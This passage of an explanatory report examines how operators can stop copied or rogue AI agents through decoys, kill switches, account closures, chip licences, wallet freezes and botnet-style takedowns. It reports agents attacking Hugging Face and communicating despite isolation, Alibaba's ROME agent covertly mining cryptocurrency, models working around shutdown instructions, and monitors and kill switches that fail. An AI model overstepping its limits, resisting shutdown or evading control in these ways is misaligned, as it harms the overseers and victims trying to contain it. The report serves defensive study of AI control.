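| Real key removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Decoy in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key was enough to prevent the theft. The decoy let the service identify the attacker and cut it off.

In November 2026 Ghifiardi let several agents attack the service at once. In one run, three of the five attackers used the decoy, and the service revoked their access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after handing out the decoy. Most of that delay was the time the agents took to use the decoy, because the service revoked each agent's access as soon as it did so. The service then refused their 58 later requests, while the other agents kept their access. In a separate test on a cloud server, an attacker had its first request refused within about a third of a second of logging in to a decoy system.

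In another run, the service revoked the legitimate agent, which had the correct key in its instructions but came across the decoy and used it instead. Only an intruder is supposed to touch a decoy, but a legitimate AI agent that tries whatever looks useful may touch one too. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong but not conclusive evidence of an intruder and keeping the response reversible. In these tests, a revocation lasted 15 minutes.

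Ghifiardi did each of these runs only once, with small models, so it's unclear how often a more capable agent would use the decoy. Ghifiardi also gave every agent its own signed identity, which let the service revoke one without affecting the rest. The purchasing agent and its copy, however, share credentials unless the firm has tied those credentials to hardware, so a supplier that saw the decoy in use might have to cut off both.

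## Kill switches for processes, hosted models and computing power

An unregistered copy that never contacts a verifier can still compare prices, email a supplier's sales desk and start further copies. To prevent that, somebody has to end its ability to run. A *kill switch* does this on command by ending the agent's process, its access to a model or its computing power. These are the main places for one, from the narrowest to the widest:

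| Switch | Who holds it | What it stops | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command in the agent's software | Whoever operates the program | The agent's next steps | Actions already under way, other copies |
| Ending the process | Whoever controls the server | One running program | Helpers running separately, other copies |
| Closing a hosted-model account | The model provider or its customer | Every program that relies on the account | Programs with another account or model |
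| Suspending a cloud account | The cloud provider or its customer | Every program on the account's servers | Programs at other providers |
| Refusing a chip's licence (proposed) | Whoever issues the licences | Everything running on the chip | Programs on chips that need no licence |

### Stop commands

An agent program works in a loop. It sends the model a record of the task so far, receives the next action, carries it out and adds the result to the record. Many developers build this loop with a *framework*, ready-made software that includes commands to wait until a person approves an action, cancel a run or limit how long it lasts. An operator who cancels a run will probably assume that nothing more happens.

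Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested that assumption on six open-source frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The tests used short scripted programs instead of a model, so any failure came from the framework. Khan logged when each action took effect and compared this with what the framework reported:

| Command | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Wait for approval | In all five frameworks that ask before acting, another action from the same step took effect during the wait |
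| Resume after approval | Two of the five frameworks tested repeated an action that had already taken effect |
| Cancel | In all six, an action could take effect after the framework had reported the cancellation |
| Time limit | In three, an action took effect after the framework had reported that time was up; a fourth reported it only once the action had finished |

Whether cancelling an action stopped it often depended on how the action was written to run, which an operator can't see. In the Python frameworks, actions running on a separate thread, alongside the main program, continued after cancellation. Three of those frameworks did stop actions written to allow interruption, but LangGraph's JavaScript version did not.

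Khan considers the approval failure more serious than the late cancellation, which lets through only the action already under way. Suppose the purchasing agent asks a manager to approve an order and, in the same step, emails the firm's price list to a supplier. The order waits, but the email goes out before the manager decides. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph programs, all 577 actions scheduled alongside the approval request took effect during the wait, while none of the 694 actions due later did.

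These tests show that the failure can occur, but they don't show how common it is in real deployments, and Khan doesn't claim that they do. When Khan used live models, 215 of 1,200 runs let an action through during the wait. In more natural retail tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the failure could not occur.

Khan also tried Temporal, a system that companies use to manage long-running jobs. An action that regularly reported back to Temporal received the cancellation and stopped. Without those reports, the same action still took effect after the cancellation. Khan proposes SoundGate, a separate program that must admit every action before it takes effect. In the tests, it blocked all the failures and added about a thousandth of a second to each change. But like the hardware keys and ledgers, it works only on actions that pass through it.

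*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) covers similar problems in the software around the model. Checking for a stop once per step takes little work but can let a tool run after the stop. Checking before every tool call and model request prevents this but requires more checks. A stop should also withdraw any open approval requests, so that nobody approves an action for an agent that has already stopped. A command can still keep running if someone kills the run that launched it at the wrong moment during start-up. One of the paper's own stop tests failed once in ten runs, and nobody found out why.

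An operator can also tell the model to stop through a message, placed either in the conversation or in the output of the agent's last command. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) sets out an experiment that compares the two placements. The message works only if the model complies. In experiments, models have sometimes worked around instructions to shut down, so a stop that other software enforces is more dependable.

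### Ending the process and its helpers

Whoever controls a server can tell its operating system to end the agent's process, whatever the model or the framework does. The agent then takes no further steps on that server unless other software there restarts it. Operators often set up automatic restarts so that a crash doesn't interrupt a service, and they have to turn these off before ending the process.

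Ending a supervisor's process doesn't end its helpers on other servers. To stop them all, the firm needs a lineage record showing which agent started which. Suppose a supervisor starts five helpers, each of those starts five more, and each of these starts another five, for a total of 155. If the record omits one helper in the middle layer and everything below it, six helpers keep running. The firm should block new starts before it ends processes one by one, because it may never finish if helpers can still start new ones. A time limit on each helper eventually stops any missing from the record, and a cap limits how many helpers there can be.

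*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes deployments by who governs the agents. A firm can shut down the whole family by itself only if it governs every agent in it. If the purchasing agent has handed a job to another company's agent, the firm has to ask that company to stop its agent.

### Products sold as kill switches

Some products called kill switches withdraw an agent's authority but leave it running. Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, offers one that an administrator has to operate by hand, disabling the agent's record, the linked application and the server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing ones stay valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them. As of June 2026, unusual behaviour by the agent did not trigger the switch automatically, though Okta planned to add this. Customers who want a fast response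 have to set up their own alerts and have someone ready to act on them.

If the firm completed Okta's three steps at noon and did nothing else, the purchasing agent and its copy could keep ordering until their last tokens expired, at 12:10 at the latest. Both programs would still be running after that.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a similar product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. An operator can stop one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but the Axios article reports no test of this.

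Sentry, which the chip maker Nvidia announced in September 2026, is meant to stop the agent itself. It runs on a BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic, so it doesn't depend on the processor running the agent. In one of Nvidia's designs, the BlueField-4 sits between the agent and its model, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026). Sentry can therefore observe the agent's requests without relying on the agent to report them. It can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross a boundary its operator has set.

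NVIDIA (2026), the manufacturer, claims that this takes milliseconds, but that isn't an independent measurement. Even if the figure is accurate, it covers only the response to an attempt to cross a boundary, which an agent doesn't make when it orders forty unwanted printers within its spending limit. Sentry also needs supported hardware, so it can't stop a copy on an ordinary server elsewhere. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* reasonably calls it a safety net rather than a universal off switch.

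Even a fast kill switch can be used too late if nobody notices the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring was tested against 40 simulated attacks, each tried ten times. It never caught 20 of them and caught only eight every time. A faster switch would have made no difference to those 20. Ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to spot, since these attacks were designed to test the monitor.

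### Closing a hosted-model account

Closing a hosted-model account leaves every copy of an agent that relies on the account unable to choose its next action, wherever the copy runs. Neither the firm nor the provider has to find the copies, because each one has to contact the provider at every step. If the purchasing agent's copy had kept using the firm's model account, closing it at noon would have stopped both the agent and its copy at their next step. But an ordinary script that the copy had scheduled for the afternoon would still have run, since a script doesn't need a model.

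The provider may notice a copy before the firm does, because it can see the requests each program sends to the model and may see the same key being used from two unrelated networks. The firm can't see either of these unless the provider tells it.

Closing the account also stops any other agents the firm runs through it. To avoid this, the firm can give each agent its own key and revoke only the key of the agent it wants to stop. It still can't cut off a copy without also cutting off the original, because both have the same key.

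The method fails if the copy gets its answers from somewhere else:

- If it runs an open-weight model, as the copy in the example does, no provider has to answer its requests.
- If someone has stolen a hosted model's weights and runs them on another machine, the provider can close every account it has without affecting that machine.
- If the copy has an account with a second provider, only that provider can refuse its requests.

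A program can switch to a second provider without any intention to escape. Its developer may have set it to use a backup model whenever a request fails, so that it keeps working through an outage. Closing the program's account would trigger the same switch. The firm can close both accounts if it owns them, but it probably won't know about one that the copy has opened.

A provider can go further and withdraw a model from all its customers, which also stops copies on accounts the firm doesn't know about. This does much more harm, since every legitimate user loses the model too. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that this could disrupt critical services, and raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should decide when AI is built into business software.

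### Suspending a cloud account

A cloud provider can suspend an account and stop every program on the servers rented through it. The customer can usually shut down the servers too. Like closing a model account, this works even on copies that nobody has recorded, but only if they run on those servers.

The purchasing agent's copy is at another provider, so the search has to begin again there. The suppliers' logs should show the network address the copy's orders came from, which normally identifies the provider unless the copy sent its orders through another machine.

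The firm then has to persuade a provider it has no contract with to cut off a customer. That provider needs its own reason to act, and a customer running a language model and placing orders looks ordinary. The provider can't simply take the firm's word, because a dishonest firm could tell the same story to shut down a competitor. The firm could show that the server is using its signing key, but it would still have to show that the customer has no right to use the key. The firm's own cloud provider can confirm that it has stopped the original agent, but that doesn't show who is renting the other server.

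When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, control was similarly divided. Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its own systems, but they were also working from a customer's environment at Modal, a cloud company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that Hugging Face contacted Modal to get them locked out there too.

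A suspended program can't move, so an agent keeps running only if it has already moved or copied itself elsewhere. Suppose two copies run at two providers, and each can set up a replacement in an hour, about as long as copying took in Palisade's tests. If the providers act a day apart, the remaining copy has time to replace the first. To stop both, the providers have to act within the same hour, so one may have to wait while the other checks the evidence.

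Stopping an agent also requires someone who wants it stopped. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper, considers agents that run on infrastructure without a kill switch and whose principal has died or lost the keys. Nobody monitors such an agent, and its behaviour may gradually drift from what the principal wanted. If the agent ran on an ordinary rented server, the provider could suspend it, but might have no reason to as long as someone or something kept paying.

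### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was much better placed than the firm in the example because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running OpenAI's models on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could have stopped them all at any time, but it first had to know that they needed stopping.

METR found that the 700 or so attackers belonged to a group of about 1,200 agents that were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. OpenAI had an earlier warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in its research systems. Staff traced this to a test of the models' hacking skills, but those on call advised that they didn't need to stop the test, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August. This is how the agents were eventually stopped:

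| Date | What happened | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 July | OpenAI took a compromised internal server offline and revoked the agents' credentials | OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July |
| 12 July | Many agents stopped at the same moment | Other agents continued the attack |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locked out the rest | The agents' access to OpenAI's own systems |
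| 19–20 July | After a new alert, OpenAI stopped the tests, ended six programs and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created | Other work using the same family of models |
| By 23 July | Staff reported all work with that family shut down, and OpenAI locked away the weights | One overlooked version of the model |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives | The overlooked version |
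| 29 July | OpenAI found that version and shut it down | None reported |

The biggest drop in activity came around 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once. All eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR thinks an outside process probably ended them, because the agents hadn't been discussing a common deadline, but it couldn't establish the cause. The drop seems to have been unrelated to the attack, because OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack and so can't have stopped the agents in response.

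Hugging Face revoked the remaining agents' access the next day, but they could still run. One agent attributed the resulting errors to an overloaded service and decided to wait until it recovered. Another told the others that its credential no longer worked.

Stopping an agent also left its stored data in place. On 19 July, agents in a separate test, running a different model, found key material that earlier agents had left on an internal server and used it to regain administrator access. Besides ending processes, OpenAI therefore disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, rebuilt compromised systems and blocked the test from running.

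Each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies then realised, a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out, that they were probably investigating the same incident.

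It took another nine days to find the last version of the model, which was easy to miss because it had little activity. An organisation that doesn't know everything it is running has to search for its own models as it would for an unregistered copy. Other searches are unlikely to be easier than this one, because OpenAI owned the computers the model ran on.

OpenAI is building tools to halt tests by type of work, agent or task. Staff should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. OpenAI is also working on automatic shutdown in case nobody responds. Thirty minutes would have been fast enough in July, when the agents needed most of a day to spread through Hugging Face's systems. It would be slow for the purchasing agent's copy, which could send 18,000 requests in that time at ten a second.

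OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the incident is a favourable test, because OpenAI's researchers used what they had learned from it to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). The monitor may be less effective in an incident that looks different.

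### Chips that need a licence

A switch in the chip could work even if an agent had moved to a provider that refused to help. Axios reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with valid authorisation, which CNAS calls an operating licence. If the licence had to be renewed, like a lease, the issuer could stop a chip simply by letting its licence lapse.

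As with any lease, a shorter licence would stop a copy sooner but make an outage at the issuer more disruptive. If licences lasted an hour, an hour-long outage could stop every chip that depends on the issuer, disrupting the hospitals, banks and other customers that use those chips.

A licence would also apply to a chip rather than an agent, so refusing one would stop every program on the chip, including those of innocent customers. The issuer would first have to learn which chip the copy was using, which normally only the cloud provider knows. But a provider willing to share this information could suspend the account itself. A chip licence would therefore be most useful where the provider won't cooperate or where the agent's operator owns the hardware.

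The main practical difficulty is covering enough chips. Chips already in use would keep working without a licence unless their makers could add the requirement later. CNAS says that the countries with access to the technology would have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge AI chips include the mechanism. If one manufacturer left it out, people could avoid the control by buying that manufacturer's chips. Small models can also run on household devices, as Zhou and Freeman's tests showed, and a rule for cutting-edge chips wouldn't cover those devices. Versions of the technology already exist, but CNAS says that they would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

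The political objection is that whoever issues the licences could switch off much more than rogue agents. A government could use this power against a foreign rival or a company it disliked, so other countries would have good reason not to buy chips it could disable. An attacker who broke into the issuer could do the same damage. Dividing the decision among several countries would make abuse harder, but one of them could then more easily block an urgent shutdown.

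Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the whole internet. Members of Congress have proposed something less ambitious: requiring the developers of the most powerful systems to be able to halt them. Rebholz advises companies to control their own agents and defend their systems against everyone else's. For the suppliers in the example, that means checking every order properly, because they can't count on anyone to switch off the server it came from.

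## Agents that hold their own money

The purchasing agent's copy can pay for its own server from the $5,000 wallet, so the firm can't stop it by leaving a bill unpaid. The copy could also buy access to a hosted model through an account the firm doesn't control. How long the money lasts depends on how much the copy spends and earns.

### The survival condition

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call an agent self-funding if its expected income over some period, such as a week, covers what it spends on running a model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent with savings can also run at a loss for a while. If it has *W* dollars in reserve, earns *y* dollars an hour and spends *c* dollars an hour, it can keep going for *T* hours as long as

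*W* + *yT* ≥ *cT*.

If *y* is at least as large as *c*, the money never runs out. Otherwise it lasts *W* / (*c* − *y*) hours.

The copy's main expense is hardware to run its open-weight model. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself across three machines in Palisade's test, needs one data-centre processor. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median rental price of $1.60 an hour in November 2026 for processors released between 2020 and 2023. At that price, $5,000 would rent one for 3,125 hours, or about 130 days.

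Better hardware uses up the money faster. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, cites a market median of $3.39 an hour for one Nvidia H100. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) gives AWS's price for a server with eight of them as $47.757 an hour. The last column below assumes an income of $200 a week, which is what one blog-writing agent reportedly earned in its best-known week:

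| Hardware | Price per hour | Income needed to break even | $5,000 lasts, with no income | $5,000 lasts, with $200 a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One processor from 2020–2023 | $1.60 | $38 a day | 130 days | 509 days |
| One H100 | $3.39 | $81 a day | 61 days | 95 days |
| AWS server with eight H100s | $47.76 | $1,146 a day | 4.4 days | 4.5 days |

These times are overestimates because they count only the cost of hardware. They also assume a single copy. Ten copies, each renting a processor at $1.60 an hour, would empty the same wallet in 13 days.

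Taking the money away doesn't stop the copy immediately if it has paid for its server in advance. AWS, for example, sells the eight-processor server as prepaid capacity. If the copy had paid $1,152 at 11:30 for 30 days of a cheaper server, the firm could recover the other $3,848 at noon, but the server would keep running until the 30 days were over.

### Who can stop a payment

People use "wallet" for several arrangements. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that buy and sell, includes payment credentials that a person has delegated to an agent as well as wallets for crypto-assets. They differ mainly in who else can control the money:

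| Where the money is | Who can stop a payment | How fast | What a copy with the agent's files can spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card or bank account in the firm's name | The firm or its bank | From the next payment the bank checks | Up to the card's limit, until the firm blocks it |
| Smart-contract wallet with a spending permission | The firm | Once the blockchain records the revocation | Up to the permission's limit, until then |
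| Wallet whose key the agent holds | Only the asset's issuer, if it has one | Minutes to days | Everything |
| Wallet whose key is sealed in secure hardware | The asset's issuer, or whoever can switch the hardware off | At once, if that person acts | Nothing, because the key isn't in the files |

An agent's money is easiest to control when it is in a bank account. The firm calls the bank, which declines further payments, although payments it has already approved may still go through.

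A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The firm can put its money in one and sign a permission for the agent to spend, say, $200 a day. The contract acts as the verifier by checking every payment against that permission. With this limit, the copy could have taken at most $200 between 11:00 and noon. Minfin's *Coinbase запустил криптовалютные кошельки для ИИ-агентов* (2026) reports that the crypto exchange Coinbase offers agents wallets that work within permissions their owner sets beforehand.

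The agent may also be able to pass part of its permission to helpers. Redelegator Finance's *Revocable Kill-Switch* describes a design in which cancelling the firm's original permission also cancels every permission derived from it, in one transaction. The cancellation takes effect only once that transaction is in the ledger, although the company calls it instant. Ethereum, the largest blockchain for smart contracts, adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds. Cancelling permissions this way is still much better than sending a revocation to dozens of suppliers, because all the payments go through one contract and no second gateway could fail to receive the revocation.

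If the agent holds the wallet's key, there is no permission for the firm to revoke. Qu and colleagues point out that control of such a wallet depends on having the key, and that nobody can disable the wallet itself. But if the firm kept its own copy of the key, it can move the money to a new wallet without asking anyone. This is probably the firm's best option, and it should do this first, because the copied agent can move the money too.

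If the key is sealed in hardware, a copy of the agent can't read it, but neither can the firm. The firm can stop the payments by switching off the machine, but the money is then stuck unless the developer provided a way to recover it. If somebody else operates the machine, the firm can't switch it off. It is safer to give the firm access to the key and keep it from the agent. Minfin describes tools from the software company Lightning Labs that let an agent pay in bitcoin without direct access to the private keys.

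When an agent makes copies, the developer also has to decide whether they share a wallet. Qu and colleagues note that a developer can restrain all the copies by withdrawing the money from a shared wallet. If the copies have separate wallets, the developer lacks this control, and anyone trying to cut off their money would have to find each wallet. In a third arrangement, each copy keeps a private wallet and pays part of its surplus to the developer. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer the arrangements that bring them money, so fully independent copies would probably come later.

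### What a freeze can reach

If the firm has no key and no permission to revoke, it has to ask someone else to freeze the money. This works best with *stablecoins*, tokens meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. The largest are USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by Circle. Either company can blacklist a wallet's address, and the token's contract then blocks transfers from it.

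Both companies use this power a lot. *StableAML* (2026) cites totals of more than $4 billion frozen in USDT and $1 billion in USDC. The security company BlockSec counted $1.26 billion of USDT frozen in 2025. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) reports that Tether's largest freeze, in January 2026, covered $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company.

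A freeze covers only the addresses someone has identified, so it misses money that the copy has already moved to addresses nobody has identified. A list of revoked credentials has the same limitation, because it covers only the credentials someone knows about.

The firm also can't order a freeze. According to EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, Tether works with more than 340 law enforcement agencies in 65 countries and acts on their requests, often before any formal legal process. The firm would probably have to report a theft to the police, and $5,000 is unlikely to be a priority. Tether also has reason to be careful about freezing tokens. EMM Legal reports that only 3.6% of blacklisted addresses have ever been removed from the list and that Tether permanently destroyed more than half of the USDT it froze in 2025. BlockSec explains that the authorities take custody of the money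 when Tether destroys the frozen tokens and issues new ones.

A freeze takes time even after the issuer decides to act. On the Tron blockchain, one person at Tether submits the request and a second confirms it, up to 44 minutes later according to BlockSec. During that time the request is public and the owner can still move the money. AMLBot's *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals* (2025) estimates that owners moved more than $78 million during such delays on Tron and Ethereum.

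Elem and Talmon compared how quickly different kinds of decision-makers stopped thefts and other emergencies on blockchains, using 52 cases with reliable timings:

| Who decides | Typical time from detection to action | Share of cases contained |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed group of keyholders | About 30 minutes | 38% |
| A council or committee | 60–90 minutes | 54% |
| A vote or community-wide decision | Days to weeks | 88% |

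The slowest group had the highest success rate, but it included only five cases, and several of those involved recovering money that somebody else had already frozen. None of the 52 cases involved an AI agent, so the times are more useful here than the success rates. If a group of keyholders needed 30 minutes to freeze the $5,000, the copy would have time to spend all of it.

*Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines freezes of more than $1.5 billion in USDT and USDC on Ethereum from November 2017 to August 2025. At least 7.3% of the USDT addresses and 18.7% of the USDC addresses were already empty when the freeze took effect. A freeze is an ordinary transaction, so a transfer that enters the ledger before it succeeds. Wu and colleagues found cases where the issuer sent its freeze first but the owner's transfer still entered the ledger before it. Other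 owners may have emptied their wallets earlier for unrelated reasons, so the percentages don't measure how often this happened.

An issuer also might not use its power. The US Treasury accused the Huione group of laundering billions of dollars. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, found that Huione's wallets kept sending huge sums in USDT while US authorities were cutting the group off from the financial system.

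Bitcoin and Ethereum's own currency, ether, have no issuer that could be asked to freeze funds. The people who run a blockchain can sometimes freeze money themselves. Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 blockchains in which 16 had a working freeze function and another 19 could have added one with minor changes. The remaining four-fifths or so had neither. Participants in Sui, one of the blockchains surveyed, froze $162 million after a theft in 2025. Ethereum's users agreed to change the ledger after a large theft in 2016, but they would not do this over a purchasing agent's wallet.

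Even coins without an issuer are useful to an agent only if somebody accepts them. An exchange can freeze coins it holds for a customer, and a payment processor can decline a payment. A company that sells computing power can demand proof of identity before taking payment, or suspend the server later regardless of the customer's balance. Qu and colleagues found that some model and cloud services accept cryptocurrency, so the firm can't assume that every seller will ask who is paying.

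### Money people gave and money agents earned

Developers have given agents wallets for several years, but there is much less evidence of agents paying their own way.

The best-known case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) reports that the chatbot received a wallet containing a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, which it promoted until its holdings were worth more than $1 million. The promotion presumably helped raise their value, but the holdings were closer to a gift that went up in value than to a regular income. Such a gift could still matter a great deal for revocation, because if an agent could sell its tokens at that price, $1 million would rent an H100 GPU for more than 33 years.

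In February 2026 the developer Roland Bewick announced that his agent, Molty21, had used bitcoin to buy a server and model credits for a second agent, AuTomek, without human help. Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d'un agent IA OpenClaw* also quotes the seller of the credits, who called it the first documented case of an agent buying from them autonomously. This shows that an agent with money can set up another agent through ordinary purchases, which the worm experiments didn't test. The article doesn't mention Molty21 earning any money, so the bitcoin presumably came from Bewick.

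Another developer, Sigil Wen, announced an AI that "finances its own existence", improves itself and replicates, according to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?*. The newsletter Bankless describes the published template, called Automaton, as a program that regularly checks its wallet, spends less when its balance is low and stops when the balance reaches zero. Neither article says how much an Automaton has earned.

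The most detailed accounts come from a blog written in the voice of an AI agent. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, samiopenlife reports a budget of $30 a day for running the model. The agent earned its $50 from a single job in the second week. Two publishing platforms closed its accounts without explanation, and a marketplace for agents rejected all its bids. Nobody has verified these numbers. If they are right, the agent earned about 2% of its costs and would have stopped almost immediately without the person supplying the budget.

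| Agent | What people provided | What it earned | What it spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | A wallet and tokens | No regular income reported; tokens rose above $1 million | Not reported |
| Molty21 | Presumably its bitcoin | None reported | A server and model credits, amount not reported |
| samiopenlife's agent | $30 a day | $50 in 79 days | About $2,370 |
| Blog-writing agent | Not reported | About $200 in one week | Not reported |

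The last row describes an agent that published more than 2,000 articles, a case Qu and colleagues cite from a LinkedIn post. Renting a processor full-time at $1.60 an hour costs $269 a week, so even this agent would have lost money if it had done so.

Qu and colleagues also cite the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. Manus, a commercial agent, completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard. That result is from 2025 and probably understates what current agents can do. An agent can also finish a job but spend more on it than the customer pays, so completion rates alone don't show whether it makes a profit. Qu and colleagues found no comprehensive benchmark that measured income and costs together.

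### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

An agent can also cut its costs by using computing power that someone else pays for. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes this happening during the training of ROME, a model for software work.

The team first learned of the activity from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which detected attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining (doing calculations for a blockchain in return for new coins). The team suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. When the alerts kept returning, they compared the times with the training logs and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had diverted graphics processors from training to mining. In a separate incident, it had opened a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside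 address that could have allowed remote access. Neither action was part of its tasks or necessary to complete them.

The headline of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) overstates the evidence. The agent was still running on servers that Alibaba's team could switch off, and the team's paper doesn't describe a copy elsewhere. The paper also doesn't mention a wallet or how much the agent mined, so the case doesn't show that an agent obtained money it could spend. The team attributes the behaviour to trial-and-error training but doesn't explain why the agent started mining in particular.

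The Alibaba case is more worrying as evidence about costs. An agent that rents a processor to mine coins will probably lose money, since the owner would be unlikely to rent it out if mining earned more. An agent that uses somebody else's processor without permission pays nothing, so any income satisfies the survival condition. But the owner has a reason to look for the missing capacity and can shut the agent down after finding it. Alibaba's ordinary security monitoring detected the mining, although the team took some time to work out who was responsible.

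### Whether money makes an agent unstoppable

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet doesn't make an agent autonomous, because it doesn't make the model more intelligent or prevent an administrator from shutting down its server. Companies that sell agent wallets often claim otherwise, on the grounds that an agent with a wallet can earn, spend and survive by itself. Agents could already make payments through conventional financial services, and a wallet adds only the convenience of paying without a person approving each transaction.

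Qu and colleagues take self-funding agents more seriously, but they agree that an agent tied to one server stops when someone turns that server off, however much money it has. To survive, it would need copies in several places and would have to replace them faster than others could remove them. It could use its money to pay for replacements, but only if it could open an account with a new provider.

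Identity checks are therefore an important obstacle. In its 2025 RepliBench tests, the AI Security Institute found that models handled cryptocurrency transactions well but failed completely at an identity check of the kind banks use. The best models have since improved, scoring over 60% in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but that score combines 11 kinds of task and doesn't show how often they passed an identity check. The institute still thought the models unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. These results are also more than a year old, which is a long time for this kind of test.

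Some businesses turn agents away even when the agents can pay. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Amazon and JPMorgan were blocking agents in October 2026, and that the difficulty was knowing whom an agent works for. A person can get around this by opening the account for the agent. This is probably the most realistic way for an agent to last a long time on its own money, and the provider and the police can then identify the person who opened the account.

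Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected to Wen's project on different grounds, arguing that it makes little sense to call such agents sovereign when the models they use belong to centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a good argument against agents that need a hosted model, but the purchasing agent's copy doesn't need one.

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-funding, self-copying agent existed when they wrote in April 2026, but argue that an agent doesn't have to be profitable at everything or all the time, and that running costs are falling. The first point seems right, since one narrow line of work that earned $38 a day would cover the rent on a cheap processor. The second is less clear. Sarı found that between October 2024 and November 2026, the median rent for processors from 2020–2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour, while rent for the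 newest ones rose from $2.12 to $5.45. Only older processors got cheaper. Costs can still fall if smaller models become able to do the same work, as Air and colleagues expect, but an agent would have to compete for customers with everyone else who can run those models.

For now, a copy seems more likely to keep itself running through a large gift or theft than through honest work, so it is worth limiting the agent's balance in advance. If the firm had kept $50 in the purchasing agent's wallet and topped it up as needed, the copy could have rented a processor for only 31 hours.

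## How botnet takedowns cut the command channel

Switching off a server stops only the copies running on it. If the purchasing agent's copy had spread to thousands of machines, the firm would need to cut off something they all depended on. Security researchers and police have long had the same problem with *botnets*, networks of computers that an operator controls without their owners' consent, usually to send spam, steal money or flood websites with traffic. They can't visit every infected machine, so they usually attack the *command channel*, the servers, domains or peer connections through which the botnet receives instructions.

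### How instructions reach the machines

Each infected machine runs a small program, a *bot*, which needs to get commands from the operator. In the simplest design, all the bots contact one server. If they find it by domain name, the operator can move to a new server and point the name there. *Proactive Botnet Countermeasures* describes a decentralised design in which each bot knows a few neighbours and passes commands on to them, so the operator can easily change which machines issue the commands.

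Defenders can block a channel or redirect it to a *sinkhole*, a server they control. Redirected bots contact the sinkhole instead of the operator, which also gives defenders the network addresses of infected machines.

The main kinds of channel, from the easiest to cut to the hardest, are:

| Channel | What defenders have to cut | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Servers at one hosting company | The company's internet connection | McColo, 2008 |
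| A fixed set of domains | All the domains at once | Waledac, 2010 |
| Domains generated by a formula | Every domain the formula will produce | Conficker, 2009 |
| Peer-to-peer connections | The links between infected machines | GameOver Zeus, 2014 |
| Addresses stored on a blockchain | Each new server the addresses lead to | Glupteba, 2021 |

### One hosting company

McColo was a Californian hosting company whose customers included the operators of several botnets. Spamhaus, which compiles blacklists of spam senders, had warned about it for years. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, recounts that the Washington Post showed its own findings to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet. Both cut McColo off on 11 November 2008, separating six major botnets from their controllers. Spam worldwide reportedly fell to as little as a third of its previous level.

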